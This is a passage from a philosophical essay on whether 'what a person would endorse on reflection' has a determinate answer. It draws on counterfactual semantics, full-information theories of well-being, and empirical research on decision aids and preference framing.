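The theory also explains why Dana's three verdicts don't contradict one another. Adding a condition to an antecedent can reverse the result. For example, a match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, Dana might endorse the script if she thought for ten minutes, lessons if she thought for a year, and neither if she thought for a year and lost her job in the second month. Each antecedent has a different closest situation, so all three verdicts can be true. So we can't infer what Dana would endorse if she knew everything from what she would endorse if she knew a little more.

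### A tie among Dana's three reflections

Suppose that Dana's three specifications are equally close. On Lewis's account, "if Dana reflected, she would endorse being taught" is false, because she endorses it in only one of the three, the year of reflection. "If Dana reflected, she would not endorse being taught" is also false. Two of the three specifications support it, but Lewis requires all of them to agree.

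Stalnaker's account needs a single closest situation, and here three are tied. He later treated such ties as a kind of vagueness, using a method called supervaluation. On this method, a sentence is true if every way of breaking the tie makes it true, false if every way makes it false, and otherwise neither. "She would endorse being taught" is true if we select the year and false if we select the ten minutes or the adviser, so it is neither true nor false.

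| Claim about what would happen if Dana reflected | Ten minutes | A year | Adviser | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She would endorse being taught | No | Yes | No | False | Neither |
| She would not endorse being taught | Yes | No | Yes | False | Neither |
| Either she would endorse being taught, or she would not | Yes | Yes | Yes | False | True |
| She would endorse some kind of help with the spreadsheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | True | True |

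The either-or claim in the table joins two separate counterfactuals. It is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that "(A > C) or (A > not-C)" is always true, where A > C means "if A were so, C would be so". Stalnaker accepts this principle and Lewis rejects it. Stalnaker can call the whole disjunction true although neither half is, because every way of breaking the tie makes one half or the other true. Lewis still accepts the ordinary law of excluded middle. He counts "she would endorse being taught" as false, but this is a weaker claim than that she would not endorse being taught. He can also accept that if Dana reflected, she would either endorse lessons or fail to, because this is a single counterfactual and its consequent holds in all three situations.

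The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives arguments on each side. In favour of Stalnaker, people seem to treat "it's not the case that you would live if you ate that mushroom" as implying that you would not live if you ate it. Judgements about probability also support him. Most people think it 50 percent likely that a fair coin would land heads if someone tossed it, and 50 percent likely that it would land tails. Since the two can't both be true, it should be 100 percent likely that one of them is, as conditional excluded middle implies.

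In Lewis's favour, it does not seem true that the French composer Bizet would have been Italian if he and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots, or that Verdi would have been French. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* has a simpler example, in which someone aged 32 considers what would be true if they were older. It is tempting to deny both that they would be 35 and that they would not be, and to say only that they might be. Lewis's account permits this, because it holds that something might happen if A were true whenever it is false that it would not happen. On this account, Dana might endorse lessons on reflection and might not.

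Stalnaker takes "might" in such sentences generally to express the speaker's ignorance, as in "for all I know, she would endorse lessons". This is awkward in Dana's case, because an observer who knew what she would endorse under every specification would have no such ignorance to express, but could still naturally say that she might endorse lessons on reflection. The probability argument for Stalnaker is also somewhat weaker here. The 50 percent in the coin example comes from the coin, but equal closeness doesn't give each specification a probability. An assistant that reported a one in three chance that Dana would endorse lessons would be adding its own assumption.

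The two accounts also give different results for a theory on which Dana's best option is whichever one she would endorse on reflection. On Lewis's account, none of her three options (lessons, the script or the explained script) is best. On Stalnaker's, it is true that exactly one of them is best, but it isn't true of any particular option that it is the best one. Lewis's result seems easier to accept, but both accounts imply that the theory fails to recommend any of the three.

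### When the shortest reflection is the closest

The three specifications may not be equally close. On an ordinary Monday, ten minutes of thought would change Dana's life much less than a year of thought would. If that makes the ten-minute situation closest, Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories both imply that she would endorse the script on reflection. That answer is definite, but the reason for it is poor, since the ten-minute situation would be closest only because it involves the least reflection of the three.

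Alan Hájek makes a general objection of this kind in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*. He argues that these accounts make some implausibly specific counterfactuals true because they consider only the most similar situations. Lewis noticed that if someone were over seven feet tall, there might be no closest height for them to have, since half an inch over is closer to their actual height than an inch over, a third of an inch is closer still, and so on. Likewise, if Dana had reflected for more than ten minutes, then for every positive whole number n, she would have gone over by less than 1/n of a second. Together these claims imply that she would not have gone over at all, which contradicts the antecedent. Stalnaker replies that such tiny differences usually don't affect closeness. This removes the contradiction, but it still seems wrong to conclude that if Dana had reflected for more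 than ten minutes, she would have stopped almost immediately after the ten minutes were up.

A question about reflection may instead cover every reasonable way of reflecting, so that "if Dana reflected" is short for "if she thought for ten minutes, or thought for a year, or talked to her adviser". People usually take "if either switch were up, the light would be on" to imply that each switch would turn the light on by itself. If the sentence about Dana works the same way, she would endorse lessons only if she endorsed them under all three specifications, however close each one was. But this inference is not reliable for every sentence with "or". Someone might truly say that if Spain had fought for the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it would have fought for the Axis. It doesn't follow that if Spain had fought for the Allies, it would have fought for the Axis.

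### Context, ties and chance

Context can often supply the conditions that an antecedent leaves unstated, as it does for a question about the distance to the station. If Dana has a meeting in fifteen minutes and asks a colleague what she would choose if she thought about it, she probably means about ten minutes of thought. If she asks her manager the same question in a talk about her career, she may mean a year. If the colleague says "the script" and the manager says "lessons", they may both be right, like the two groups talking about Caesar.

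But Dana may mean only whatever reflection suits the choice, without having a view about how much that is. If nothing else in the conversation favours one specification of that reflection, context alone does not settle which one applies.

Even if everyone agrees on one complete specification, chance may leave the outcome open. If the specification gives Dana a year, what she endorses might still depend on which of two memories happens to come to her first. Stalnaker illustrates the difficulty with two stories. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, and someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it was heads and Tweedledum is sure it was tails, and one of them must be right. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to think that either is right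 in this case.

This problem remains even if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek quotes, explains that even if coin tosses are deterministic, we can't infer the result by supposing only that you tossed the coin. We would have to suppose that you tossed it in one exact way, down to the smallest detail. Similarly, a complete specification fixes Dana's information, time, deliberation and advice, but not the state of every cell in her brain. It still covers many situations, and she may not endorse the same thing in all of them.

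E(s), the option Dana would endorse under specification s, may therefore have no single value even when s is complete. We could replace it with a chance for each option, such as 80 percent for lessons, 15 percent for the script and 5 percent for the explained script. "If Dana reflected for a year, there would be an 80 percent chance of her endorsing lessons" can be simply true even if there is no fact about which option she would endorse. Hájek favours a change of this kind for counterfactuals in general, using conditional chances instead of similarity.

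### Hájek's case against most counterfactuals

Unlike Stalnaker, Hájek thinks in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that Tweedledee's and Tweedledum's claims about the untossed coin are both false, rather than indeterminate. The coin plainly might have landed tails, and he finds it incoherent to add that it is indeterminate whether it would have landed heads. He thinks "might land tails" excludes "would land heads" just as a car's being blue all over excludes its being green all over.

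The argument applies well beyond coins, because quantum mechanics gives almost any physical process a minute chance of a bizarre outcome. There is a tiny chance that someone who jumps won't come down, so it is true that if you jumped, you might not come down. Hájek concludes that "if you jumped, you would come down" is false. He thinks most of the counterfactuals people assert are false for the same reason. Any claim about what Dana would endorse after ten minutes would presumably be false too, since there is always some chance that she would act out of character.

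The natural response, that very small chances don't count, leads to a contradiction. Suppose the rule is that anything that would have at least a 99 percent chance of happening would happen. Suppose also that Dana reflects for ten minutes on each of 500 Mondays, with a 99 percent chance of endorsing the script each time, and that each week is independent of the others. By the rule, she would endorse it each Monday, and therefore on all 500. But the chance of her endorsing it every time is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The chance of at least one exception is above 99 percent, so by the same rule she would not endorse it on all 500.

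Hájek's own version uses a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads and 100 million tosses, and more tosses can always defeat a stricter rule. The argument also needs the principle that if B would be so and C would be so, then B and C would both be so (agglomeration). Lewis, Stalnaker and Hájek all accept agglomeration, and Hájek gives up the rule about high chances. Hannes Leitgeb keeps a version of the rule and gives up agglomeration, so he can hold that Dana would endorse the script on each Monday without holding that she would endorse it on all of them.

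Other philosophers try to keep the bizarre outcomes out of the closest situations. Williams (2007) revises Lewis's account of closeness to deal with chancy laws, in response to related arguments by John Hawthorne. Hájek objects that if you come down in every closest situation, then it is no longer true that you might not come down, and he sees nothing that entitles us to deny that possibility. Karen Lewis proposes that context excludes the bizarre outcomes, so that when people talk about jumping in the ordinary way, the quantum possibilities are irrelevant and what they say is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that critics think this forces a choice between denying what physics implies about the chances and denying that an outcome with some chance of happening might happen.

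Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, suggests that some facts about what would have happened don't depend on anything else and can't be observed. We can't know that the coin would have landed heads, and in that sense it might have landed tails, but it may still be a fact that it would have landed heads. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*. If such facts exist, one of them could settle what Dana would endorse on reflection, even when her three specifications are equally close and nothing in her psychology favours one of them. The question would then have a correct answer that nobody could discover. But it is hard to see why a fact so unconnected with Dana's character, circumstances and experience should affect what is good for her.

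Hájek thinks most ordinary counterfactuals are false but still reasonable to assert. An assistant that is 99 percent sure of Dana's ten-minute verdict can therefore act on it whether or not Hájek is right. His conclusion is more damaging to a definition of Dana's good as what she would endorse, because if it is never strictly true that she would endorse something, nothing is good for her. The definition could instead refer to a high chance of endorsement, though someone would have to choose how high. The disagreement among her three specifications is a separate problem, which would remain even if each of them had a certain outcome.

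### People with unlimited knowledge

Theories that require full information involve situations far more remote than a year of thought. One of these situations can still be the closest, just as one of several distant towns can be the nearest. But if it is impossible for a human being to know every relevant fact, then on Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts every counterfactual about such a person is automatically true. It would be true that Dana-Plus would want the actual Dana to have lessons, and also true that Dana-Plus would want her not to have them. Some philosophers try to avoid this result by adding impossible situations to the theory, but they disagree about what would make one impossible situation closer than another.

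Perhaps something no longer much like a human being could have full information. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world is full of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts whether he should defer to it, and compares asking what he would value if he had a galaxy-sized brain to asking, "If I were an egg, would I be rotten?"

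Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry, but the idea of closeness helps make it more precise. Some eggs are fresh and others are rotten, and Carlsmith is no closer to one kind than the other. He also suspects that many equally qualified galaxy-sized versions of him would value very different things. To say which is closest, we would have to decide which of his present traits matter most, and many of those may not survive the change. The egg comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since an egg can't have Carlsmith's memories and affections, but a vastly enlarged Dana could still have hers. Even if her possible successors disagreed about lessons, most would presumably want the actual Dana not to drink petrol.

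The choice of ideal conditions can also settle the answer by itself, as with the "whatever-it-takes" conditions that López de Sa rules out. Kowalenko (2003), in *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox*, similarly worries that anything has any disposition we like under just the right ideal conditions. Dana is disposed to endorse lessons if the conditions include a sufficiently persuasive teacher, and to endorse the script if they include a sufficiently bad one. When the imagined person is as remote from Dana as Dana-Plus, it is harder to tell whether her verdict reflects anything about Dana or only the chosen conditions.

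Railton hoped to reach the fully informed person through a series of small changes, each of which we might be able to predict. Besides the question of order, this approach has a logical problem, because we can't always chain counterfactuals together. Stalnaker's example concerns J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely patriotic head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor to his country. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor to his country, because the second claim is about a Hoover who is still American. The inference would be valid if the second claim were about a Hoover who was both Russian by birth and a communist, but then that claim would be false. In the same way, each step towards Dana-Plus has to start from a Dana who has already taken all the earlier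 steps. To predict the effect of the thousandth fact, we would need to know how it would affect someone who has already learned 999, and what we know about the actual Dana may be little help with that.

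## Does full information fix the answer?

If Dana went through every one of those steps until she knew everything relevant to her choice, it might not matter whether she had reflected for ten minutes, for a year or with an adviser, because she would end with the same knowledge each time. Nobody would have to choose among these specifications if they all led to the same answer.

Full information removes some disagreements. Every informed version of the man with the glass of petrol would refuse to drink it. Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* also gives a reason to think full information is a natural place to stop. Someone who knows everything has no reason to delay a decision in case she learns something new.

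But Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. Knowing the facts helps the man with the petrol because he already wants gin. On a view usually credited to David Hume, people can learn from facts how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. If that is right, Dana could know exactly how much skill and how many free afternoons each option would bring her, and she would still have to decide how much she cared about skill and about free time.

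A defender of full information can reply that facts often change what people want for its own sake, as Brandt thought. But then what people end up wanting may depend on how the facts reach them.

### The same facts in different forms

Brandt's procedure requires people to represent the relevant facts vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that these can move a person differently. One of Brandt's examples is a professor offered a post in Los Angeles. Suppose the air is dirtier there than at home. The professor could read a table of pollution figures, picture the hills disappearing behind brown haze, or imagine an ordinary morning when he notices the haze for a second on his way to a lecture he enjoys giving. All three can be accurate, but the table may leave him unmoved, the picture may put him off the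 move, and the imagined morning may reconcile him to it.

Asking him to use the most vivid representation can mislead him. If he vividly imagines a fatal crash on a Los Angeles freeway, he will probably give too much weight to a small risk. If we ask him to use every accurate representation, we have to decide how long he spends on each and which he considers last. A better suggestion is that he represent each fact as he would meet it if he moved to Los Angeles. That favours the ordinary morning over the table, but it also means he needs to know what living there would be like for him.

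Velleman has a more general objection, which Campbell (2006) quotes and tries to answer in *Phenomenal Well-Being*. No human being can know everything, so the professor would need a very different mind to be fully informed. Many different changes would be enough, and what he would want might depend on which of them we imagine. Campbell adds that if we just pick one, we may be choosing arbitrarily or for the result it gives.

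### Which Dana gets the information?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. The first of his four main objections is that people's concerns change over their lives, so a person has many selves that we could idealize. In Campbell's example, Susan is 50, and we could give full information to her as she was at 5, as she was at 20, or as she is now. We might prefer Susan at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, but she has many possible futures, and each leads to a different elderly Susan. These fully informed Susans may want different things for her.

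crazy88 considers three replies. If we choose one of the selves, the choice seems ad hoc. If we combine their views, perhaps through a parliament of idealized selves, we need a way to compare how much each of them cares. And if we say that they would all agree, we need some evidence that they would.

Railton's theory suggests a less arbitrary choice. He holds that a person's good depends on facts about her at a given time, so we should idealize Susan as she is when she has to choose. This works well for a decision whose effects are soon over, such as whether Dana gets a script this Monday, but less well for a pension. A 30-year-old who cares little about old age may still care little about it when fully informed, even though she will have to live on the pension at 70.

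### Living every life

Imagining an option may not be enough to know what it would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main real example is having a first child. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but no human can know what it is like, and anyone who finds out will have a vampire's preferences.

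If Paul is right, a fully informed adviser must have had these experiences, and may no longer care about the same things as the person she advises. Paul suggests that people can reasonably make such choices to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. That may be good advice for someone wondering whether to have a child, but following it means giving up on comparing the two lives with full knowledge of both.

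Sobel also thinks that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them. He adds that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose an idealized self lives all her possible lives one after another and remembers each. Campbell points out that if many of these lives include 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock her only the first time. After that, she will not experience the news as someone living only that life would.

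Sobel therefore considers an amnesia model, which he thinks is the most plausible way for the idealized self to get the experience. She lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on. After living them all, she recovers every memory and compares the lives.

Sobel's second objection is that Dana may still be unable to judge the lives fairly. Suppose she is a devout nun in one life and a contented atheist in another. When her memories return, she remembers both taking comfort in evening prayers and finding such prayers absurd. Remembering a life this way may be very unlike living it. Her final judgment comes from a point of view she had in neither life, and Sobel doubts that it would be a reliable guide to both.

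Sobel's third objection is that the process might drive Dana mad. We could require her idealized self to be sane, but crazy88 notes that perhaps anyone similar enough to Dana to set a standard for her good would go mad too, which would leave her without an adviser. This objection seems weaker than the one about memory, since we can imagine giving Dana a sturdier mind. But the more we strengthen her mind, the less obvious it is that we can learn about Dana from the verdict.

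Campbell thinks the amnesia model can work if we ask the idealized self the simpler question of which life felt better to live, rather than which life she wants for her actual self. She can enter any life as often as she likes, with no memory of any other, and then compare it with another life. A life gets two points if it felt better than the other, one if she can't tell them apart, and none if it felt worse. For example, suppose X felt better than Z, but she can't distinguish X from Y or Y from Z. X gets three points, Y gets two and Z gets one, so the scores rank the lives even though she couldn't distinguish two of the three pairs.

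This also helps with Don Loeb's 1995 objection that the number of times people go over something can change their reaction to it, for instance by making them bored, bitter or indifferent. In Campbell's model each visit is like the first, so repetition does not make a life any less enjoyable. Campbell expects different idealized agents to agree, because they are reporting how satisfying the same experiences were. He thinks even a lab rat might be able to make such comparisons by pressing levers.

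Campbell may be right that they would agree, but he gets this agreement by asking only about satisfaction. He accepts that someone's most satisfying life might be that of a serial killer, and that most people would not want such a life even if they knew it would satisfy them most. So we could use his model to learn which life would satisfy Dana most without learning which she would endorse.

### Two lives in two orders

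The order in which a person has experiences can affect how they judge them, even when the choice is trivial. Campbell observes that an ice cream may seem worse after mint chocolate chip than after a flavour he calls Lima Bean Delight. Experiencing whole lives could have a larger effect, because it can change the standards by which a person judges them.

To see how, imagine two lives for Dana. In one she becomes a programmer and spends most days alone with difficult problems. In the other she leaves programming to her assistant and runs a choir. Let w be the weight she gives to mastering difficult things, and 1 − w the weight she gives to company. She prefers the programmer's life if w is above 0.5 and the choir if it is below, and she starts with w = 0.5. Suppose living as a programmer moves w halfway towards 1, and running the choir moves it halfway towards 0.

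| Order | w at the start | w after the first life | w after the second life | Life she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer, then choir | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Choir |
| Choir, then programmer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Programmer |

Dana has lived both lives in each case, but her final preference depends on which came last. The first life could matter more under different psychological assumptions. For example, if the second life moved w only a tenth of the way, w would end at 0.675 when she started as a programmer and at 0.325 when she started with the choir.

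Living the lives again would not necessarily help. If Dana kept alternating between them, and each continued to move w halfway, w would end up swinging between about 0.67 after programming and 0.33 after the choir, so her verdict would depend on when she stopped. Amnesia would let her start both lives at 0.5, so that she would finish one at 0.75 and the other at 0.25. But she needs some value of w to compare them once her memories return, and the example does not determine what that value would be. If she took the average, she would be back at 0.5 and have no preference.

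Order does not always change the result. If Dana's w started at 0.9 and each life moved it only a tenth of the way, it would end above 0.8 and she would prefer programming in either order. The problem is most serious when her concerns start out closely balanced or the lives would change her a lot. Experiments have found order effects in much smaller judgments, but nobody can run such an experiment on whole lives.

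Carlsmith gives an everyday example of how much can depend on what happens first. You happen to meet Suzy, a trainee doctor who admires the Stoics, and follow her to Delaware, where you start reading Seneca and make libertarian friends. Reading Seneca ten years earlier, or after meeting someone else, might have affected you differently. A fully informed version of you would eventually have all these experiences, but would still need to have them in some order.

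### An adviser unlike the person she advises

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that it may be impossible for an adviser to appreciate two lives like Dana's without being changed by either. Norlin's review of her article explains that living a life can change your tastes, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't, so choosing between lives is different from choosing between liquorice and peach. Rosati contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness. Most people could fully appreciate one of these lives only if they were already a certain sort of person. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

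Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that this adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Campbell considers a similar pair of lives, a sadist's and a philanthropist's, and concedes that nobody could fully appreciate both at once. But people can't fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, and they can still compare them. This is a good reply if the adviser only has to remember which life felt better. If she has to say which one is worth wanting, she needs concerns of her own, and Rosati asks where those would come from.

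Rosati's other argument accepts that the adviser is possible, but questions whether her wishes have any authority over the actual person. Rosati thinks a person's good must be connected to what that person cares about. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. The adviser may then want her to stop, but if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate does not have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

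Norlin says whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question. Many people probably would care in some cases. The tactless woman might want to keep her friends, and her adviser could tell her that she is about to lose them. The harder cases are those where the adviser can't appeal to anything the actual person already wants.

Sobel's fourth objection is that the adviser might look down on the person she is supposed to help. After experiencing so much, she might think her actual self is so limited that this person would be better off dead. crazy88 compares this to how people might think of their own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. They might find it hard to see such a life as worth living because they would be comparing it with what they had lost. The actual person has not lost anything, and her life may be good by any ordinary standard.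 Death can sometimes be best for someone, so we can't just forbid the adviser to recommend it, but we would need a way to tell whether she was judging the life itself or how far it falls short of her own.

Carlsmith imagines a more extreme adviser, a galaxy-brained version of himself called "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe wants to create flowing patterns of light, which he says are a bit like happiness and compares to abstract jazz. Asked whether they are conscious, he says that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that he is missing or has gone badly wrong. Knowing that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him doesn't help. Carlsmith asks whether you should consult a galaxy-brained version of your dog Fido before deciding whether to have Fido put down, and if not, why people are different.

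Much smaller changes raise the same doubt. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Full information presumably includes knowing what it is like to read this novel. He may regard it as brainwashing before he reads it, and afterwards he will think it helped him see the truth. He could hold either view while knowing exactly what the novel contains and what effect it has.

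One test is whether the influence would have worked with any message, since we have reason to distrust a speaker who could persuade us of anything. But people become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few of them regard this as brainwashing. The novel might persuade people only because of what it says. So the novel may pass this test while the love of one's home town fails it, which seems a poor result for the altruist.

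### An adviser who knows what she will decide

Full information may also interfere with deliberation. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that nobody could be both perfectly rational and omniscient. His argument, with the qualifications he adds, has three premises:

1. If an agent is certain that she will do something, and her certainty does not come from her own deliberation, she can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
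2. For any perfectly rational agent, there is some possible action that she can deliberate about.
3. An omniscient agent is certain about everything she will and won't do, and her certainty does not come from her own deliberation.

The first premise does not apply to knowledge that comes from making a decision. If you decide to mow the lawn, you may then know that you will mow it. But if an infallible oracle has already told you that you will, further deliberation seems pointless. The premise requires certainty because people can sensibly deliberate about what they merely expect to do. A writer who knows he has never finished a paper without a deadline can still deliberate about whether to finish this one, since it might be the exception, whereas an omniscient agent would already know whether it was.

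David Hunt objected that an earlier argument of this kind makes a fatalist's mistake. The fact that you will mow the lawn doesn't imply that you have no power to leave it alone. Baker replies that a perfectly rational omniscient agent would have to reason like a fatalist anyway, given some plausible assumptions about how rational people's intentions fit with their beliefs.

Baker objects to solving this problem by giving the agent only the relevant facts and leaving out what she will do. He thinks this is circular in a theory that uses her choices to explain what people have reason to do, because we would need to know what counts in favour of an action before we could say which facts are relevant. He also thinks knowledge of her own future actions is relevant, since it might make her insensitive to everything else she learns.

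Baker argues against theories like Smith's, which explain all reasons for action. He takes no position on theories of a person's good, such as Railton's. Railton may avoid the argument, because he asks what Dana-Plus would want the actual Dana to want, and people can want something while being certain that they will keep wanting it. If Dana-Plus has to deliberate to find out what she wants, she could remain ignorant of her verdict until she reaches it. This exception seems small, but she would no longer have literally full information.

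### Limiting the information

These difficulties arise mostly from requiring so much knowledge. Norlin proposes that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept such a theory, because she describes "ordinary optimal conditions" in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Under this definition, Dana would not need a superhuman brain or have to live thousands of lives.

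Norlin also points out that limiting the information does not make the good relative to each person's point of view. Someone could hold that the good is the same for everyone and that people with limited information can recognise it. He thinks the choice between full and limited information is largely a matter of detail once we have settled whether the good is relative.

These details, however, determine the answer in Dana's case. What she is capable of knowing depends on how long she has and who helps her. In ten minutes she could find out how long the lessons take. In a year she could also find out what it is like to be able to program, but only by learning to, which might change what she cares about. If the limit is what she could know without changing, we have to say how much change is too much. So we still have to choose between ten minutes and a year in order to define "capable".

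Other limits have the same problem or a worse one. Loeb argues that if we restrict people to the science of their own day, what is good for them will depend implausibly on when they live. Smoking could have been good for someone in 1900 and bad for an exactly similar person in 2000, although it did the same damage to both. Shemmer limits the adviser's recommendations by what she could reliably convey to the actual person. This would probably rule out galaxy Joe's patterns of light, since he can't explain them to Carlsmith. But Shemmer also says we have to specify a particular way the person could rationally come to have the recommended desire. Dana might come to want lessons after a conversation with her adviser but not after reading a brochure.

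We could avoid choosing a limit by giving up the idealization. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that a person's well-being consists in getting what they actually desire, and rejects the usual reasons for asking what they would desire with full information. The man with the petrol is less of a problem for this view than he first appears, because he wants gin and drinking petrol will not give it to him. But if Dana has no present desire that lessons would serve, the simple theory implies that they would do her no good, even if she would love programming by the third lesson. People who find that hard to accept will want to ask what she would desire with at least a little more information.

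It is then hard to say why they should stop at any particular point. Carlsmith imagines defining what is valuable for him as whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking each step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or more levels of checking, and compares the exercise to a game of naming the largest number. His worry applies to a process whose output is supposed to make something valuable. Someone who only wants a better decision can stop when more reflection is no longer worth the trouble, so Dana can reasonably spend ten minutes on her choice without showing that eleven would lead to the same answer.

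## How much do judgments change with more information, time, discussion or advice?

Researchers can partly test whether Dana would give the same answer after eleven minutes as after ten. They can give some people a leaflet, a weekend of discussion or a talk with a chatbot, give other people something else, and compare their answers. They can't give anyone full information or a thousand years to think, and none of the experiments below gave people more than a weekend of reflection, so we can learn little from them about what Dana-Plus would want. They are better evidence of how people's answers change with a little more information, discussion or time to think.

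### Shared shifts and divergence

Suppose Dana's colleagues rate the idea of taking lessons from 0 to 10, and their average is 4. The average rises to 6 among those who read a good guide to programming, and also to 6 among those who talk to a good adviser. This is a shared shift, because both ways of reflecting raised the average by the same amount. The result is compatible with there being one answer to what they would endorse on reflection.

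If the guide raises the average to 6 and the adviser lowers it to 2, what the colleagues would endorse depends on which way of reflecting we mean. A lasting difference counts against there being a single answer, provided neither the guide nor the adviser misled anyone. If the two groups' averages converge within a month, the difference matters less, because a specification of reflection that included the extra month would give the same result with the guide or the adviser.

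A study that only compares people's judgments before and after one kind of reflection can show that they changed, but not whether another kind would have led to different answers. To test that, researchers have to assign people at random to different kinds of reflection and compare the group averages, since nobody can read a guide and then reflect as if they had never seen it. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least some people would have answered differently in the other group. Similar averages don't rule this out, because a guide might persuade one half of the participants and an adviser the other half.

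### Information in medical decisions

The largest body of evidence on how information changes judgments comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website that explains a medical decision and the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters most to them. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, pooled 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The trials compared decision aids with usual care across 71 decisions. Patients who received an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately.

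Patients who used a decision aid were also 1.75 times as likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. If 40 in 100 patients made a matching choice under usual care, 70 in 100 would do so with an aid. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health* expresses only moderate confidence in this result because just 21 of the trials measured it. A more recent trial, *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, found no such benefit among 581 patients with severe arthritis of the hip or knee. Of the patients who used an aid during the consultation, 43 percent made a decision that was both well informed and in line with their preferences, compared with 44 percent of the others. About one in seven patients in each group were well informed but made a decision that did not match their stated preferences.

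Decision aids also help patients decide what matters to them, so some of the better match between values and choices could come from patients describing their values differently. The improvement therefore doesn't show how many patients chose differently. In the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, patients with a decision aid were 0.79 times as likely to choose major elective surgery as patients without one, and men with an aid were 0.87 times as likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. So for every 100 patients who would have chosen surgery under usual care, 79 in a group of the same size chose it with an aid. At least 21 in 100 of those who would have chosen surgery therefore chose something else because of the aid, and the number is higher if the aid also led some patients to choose surgery who would otherwise have refused it.

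The effect on prostate screening is less certain. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a review of 19 trials with 12,781 men, concludes that the aids may make no difference to whether men are screened. Perhaps many men's choices don't depend on the facts in the aids, or perhaps their doctors' habits matter more.

When information changes patients' choices, that does not count against a determinate answer. Almost everyone who appeals to reflection thinks patients should know the facts, just as the man with the glass of petrol should know what is in it. In 22 trials that measured regret, patients with and without decision aids regretted their decisions about equally, so these results do not show that the aided choices were better. It would be a more serious problem for a determinate answer if two equally accurate aids led patients to different choices.

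### Preferences that depend on the question

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were the same. Two decision aids could differ in this way without either containing an error, and so could lead people to different judgments.

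A person's stated preference can depend on the form of the question as well as its wording. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began in the 1970s, people considered two bets, a good chance of a small prize and a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the first bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the second. Choosing can also change a preference. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

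Dana's preference about lessons may be weak in this way. She might have no settled view until the assistant asks her, and her answer might depend on whether it asks her to rank the three options or to say how many hours each would be worth. Many other preferences are surely more robust. For example, the petrol is unlikely to seem attractive however the question is worded.

A defender of reflective endorsement can reply that these effects are mistakes that people would correct if they thought carefully. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this on professional philosophers and other academics, whose work requires careful thought. They used two kinds of problem. One asked participants to choose between programmes for fighting a deadly disease, and described the results either as lives saved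 or as deaths. The other was the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, and in another the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

Some participants had to wait before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to use the time to consider different versions of the case or different ways of describing it. The delay did not reduce the effects of wording or order. The philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics. So were those who said they already had a stable opinion about the case, and even those who said they were experts on the issue.

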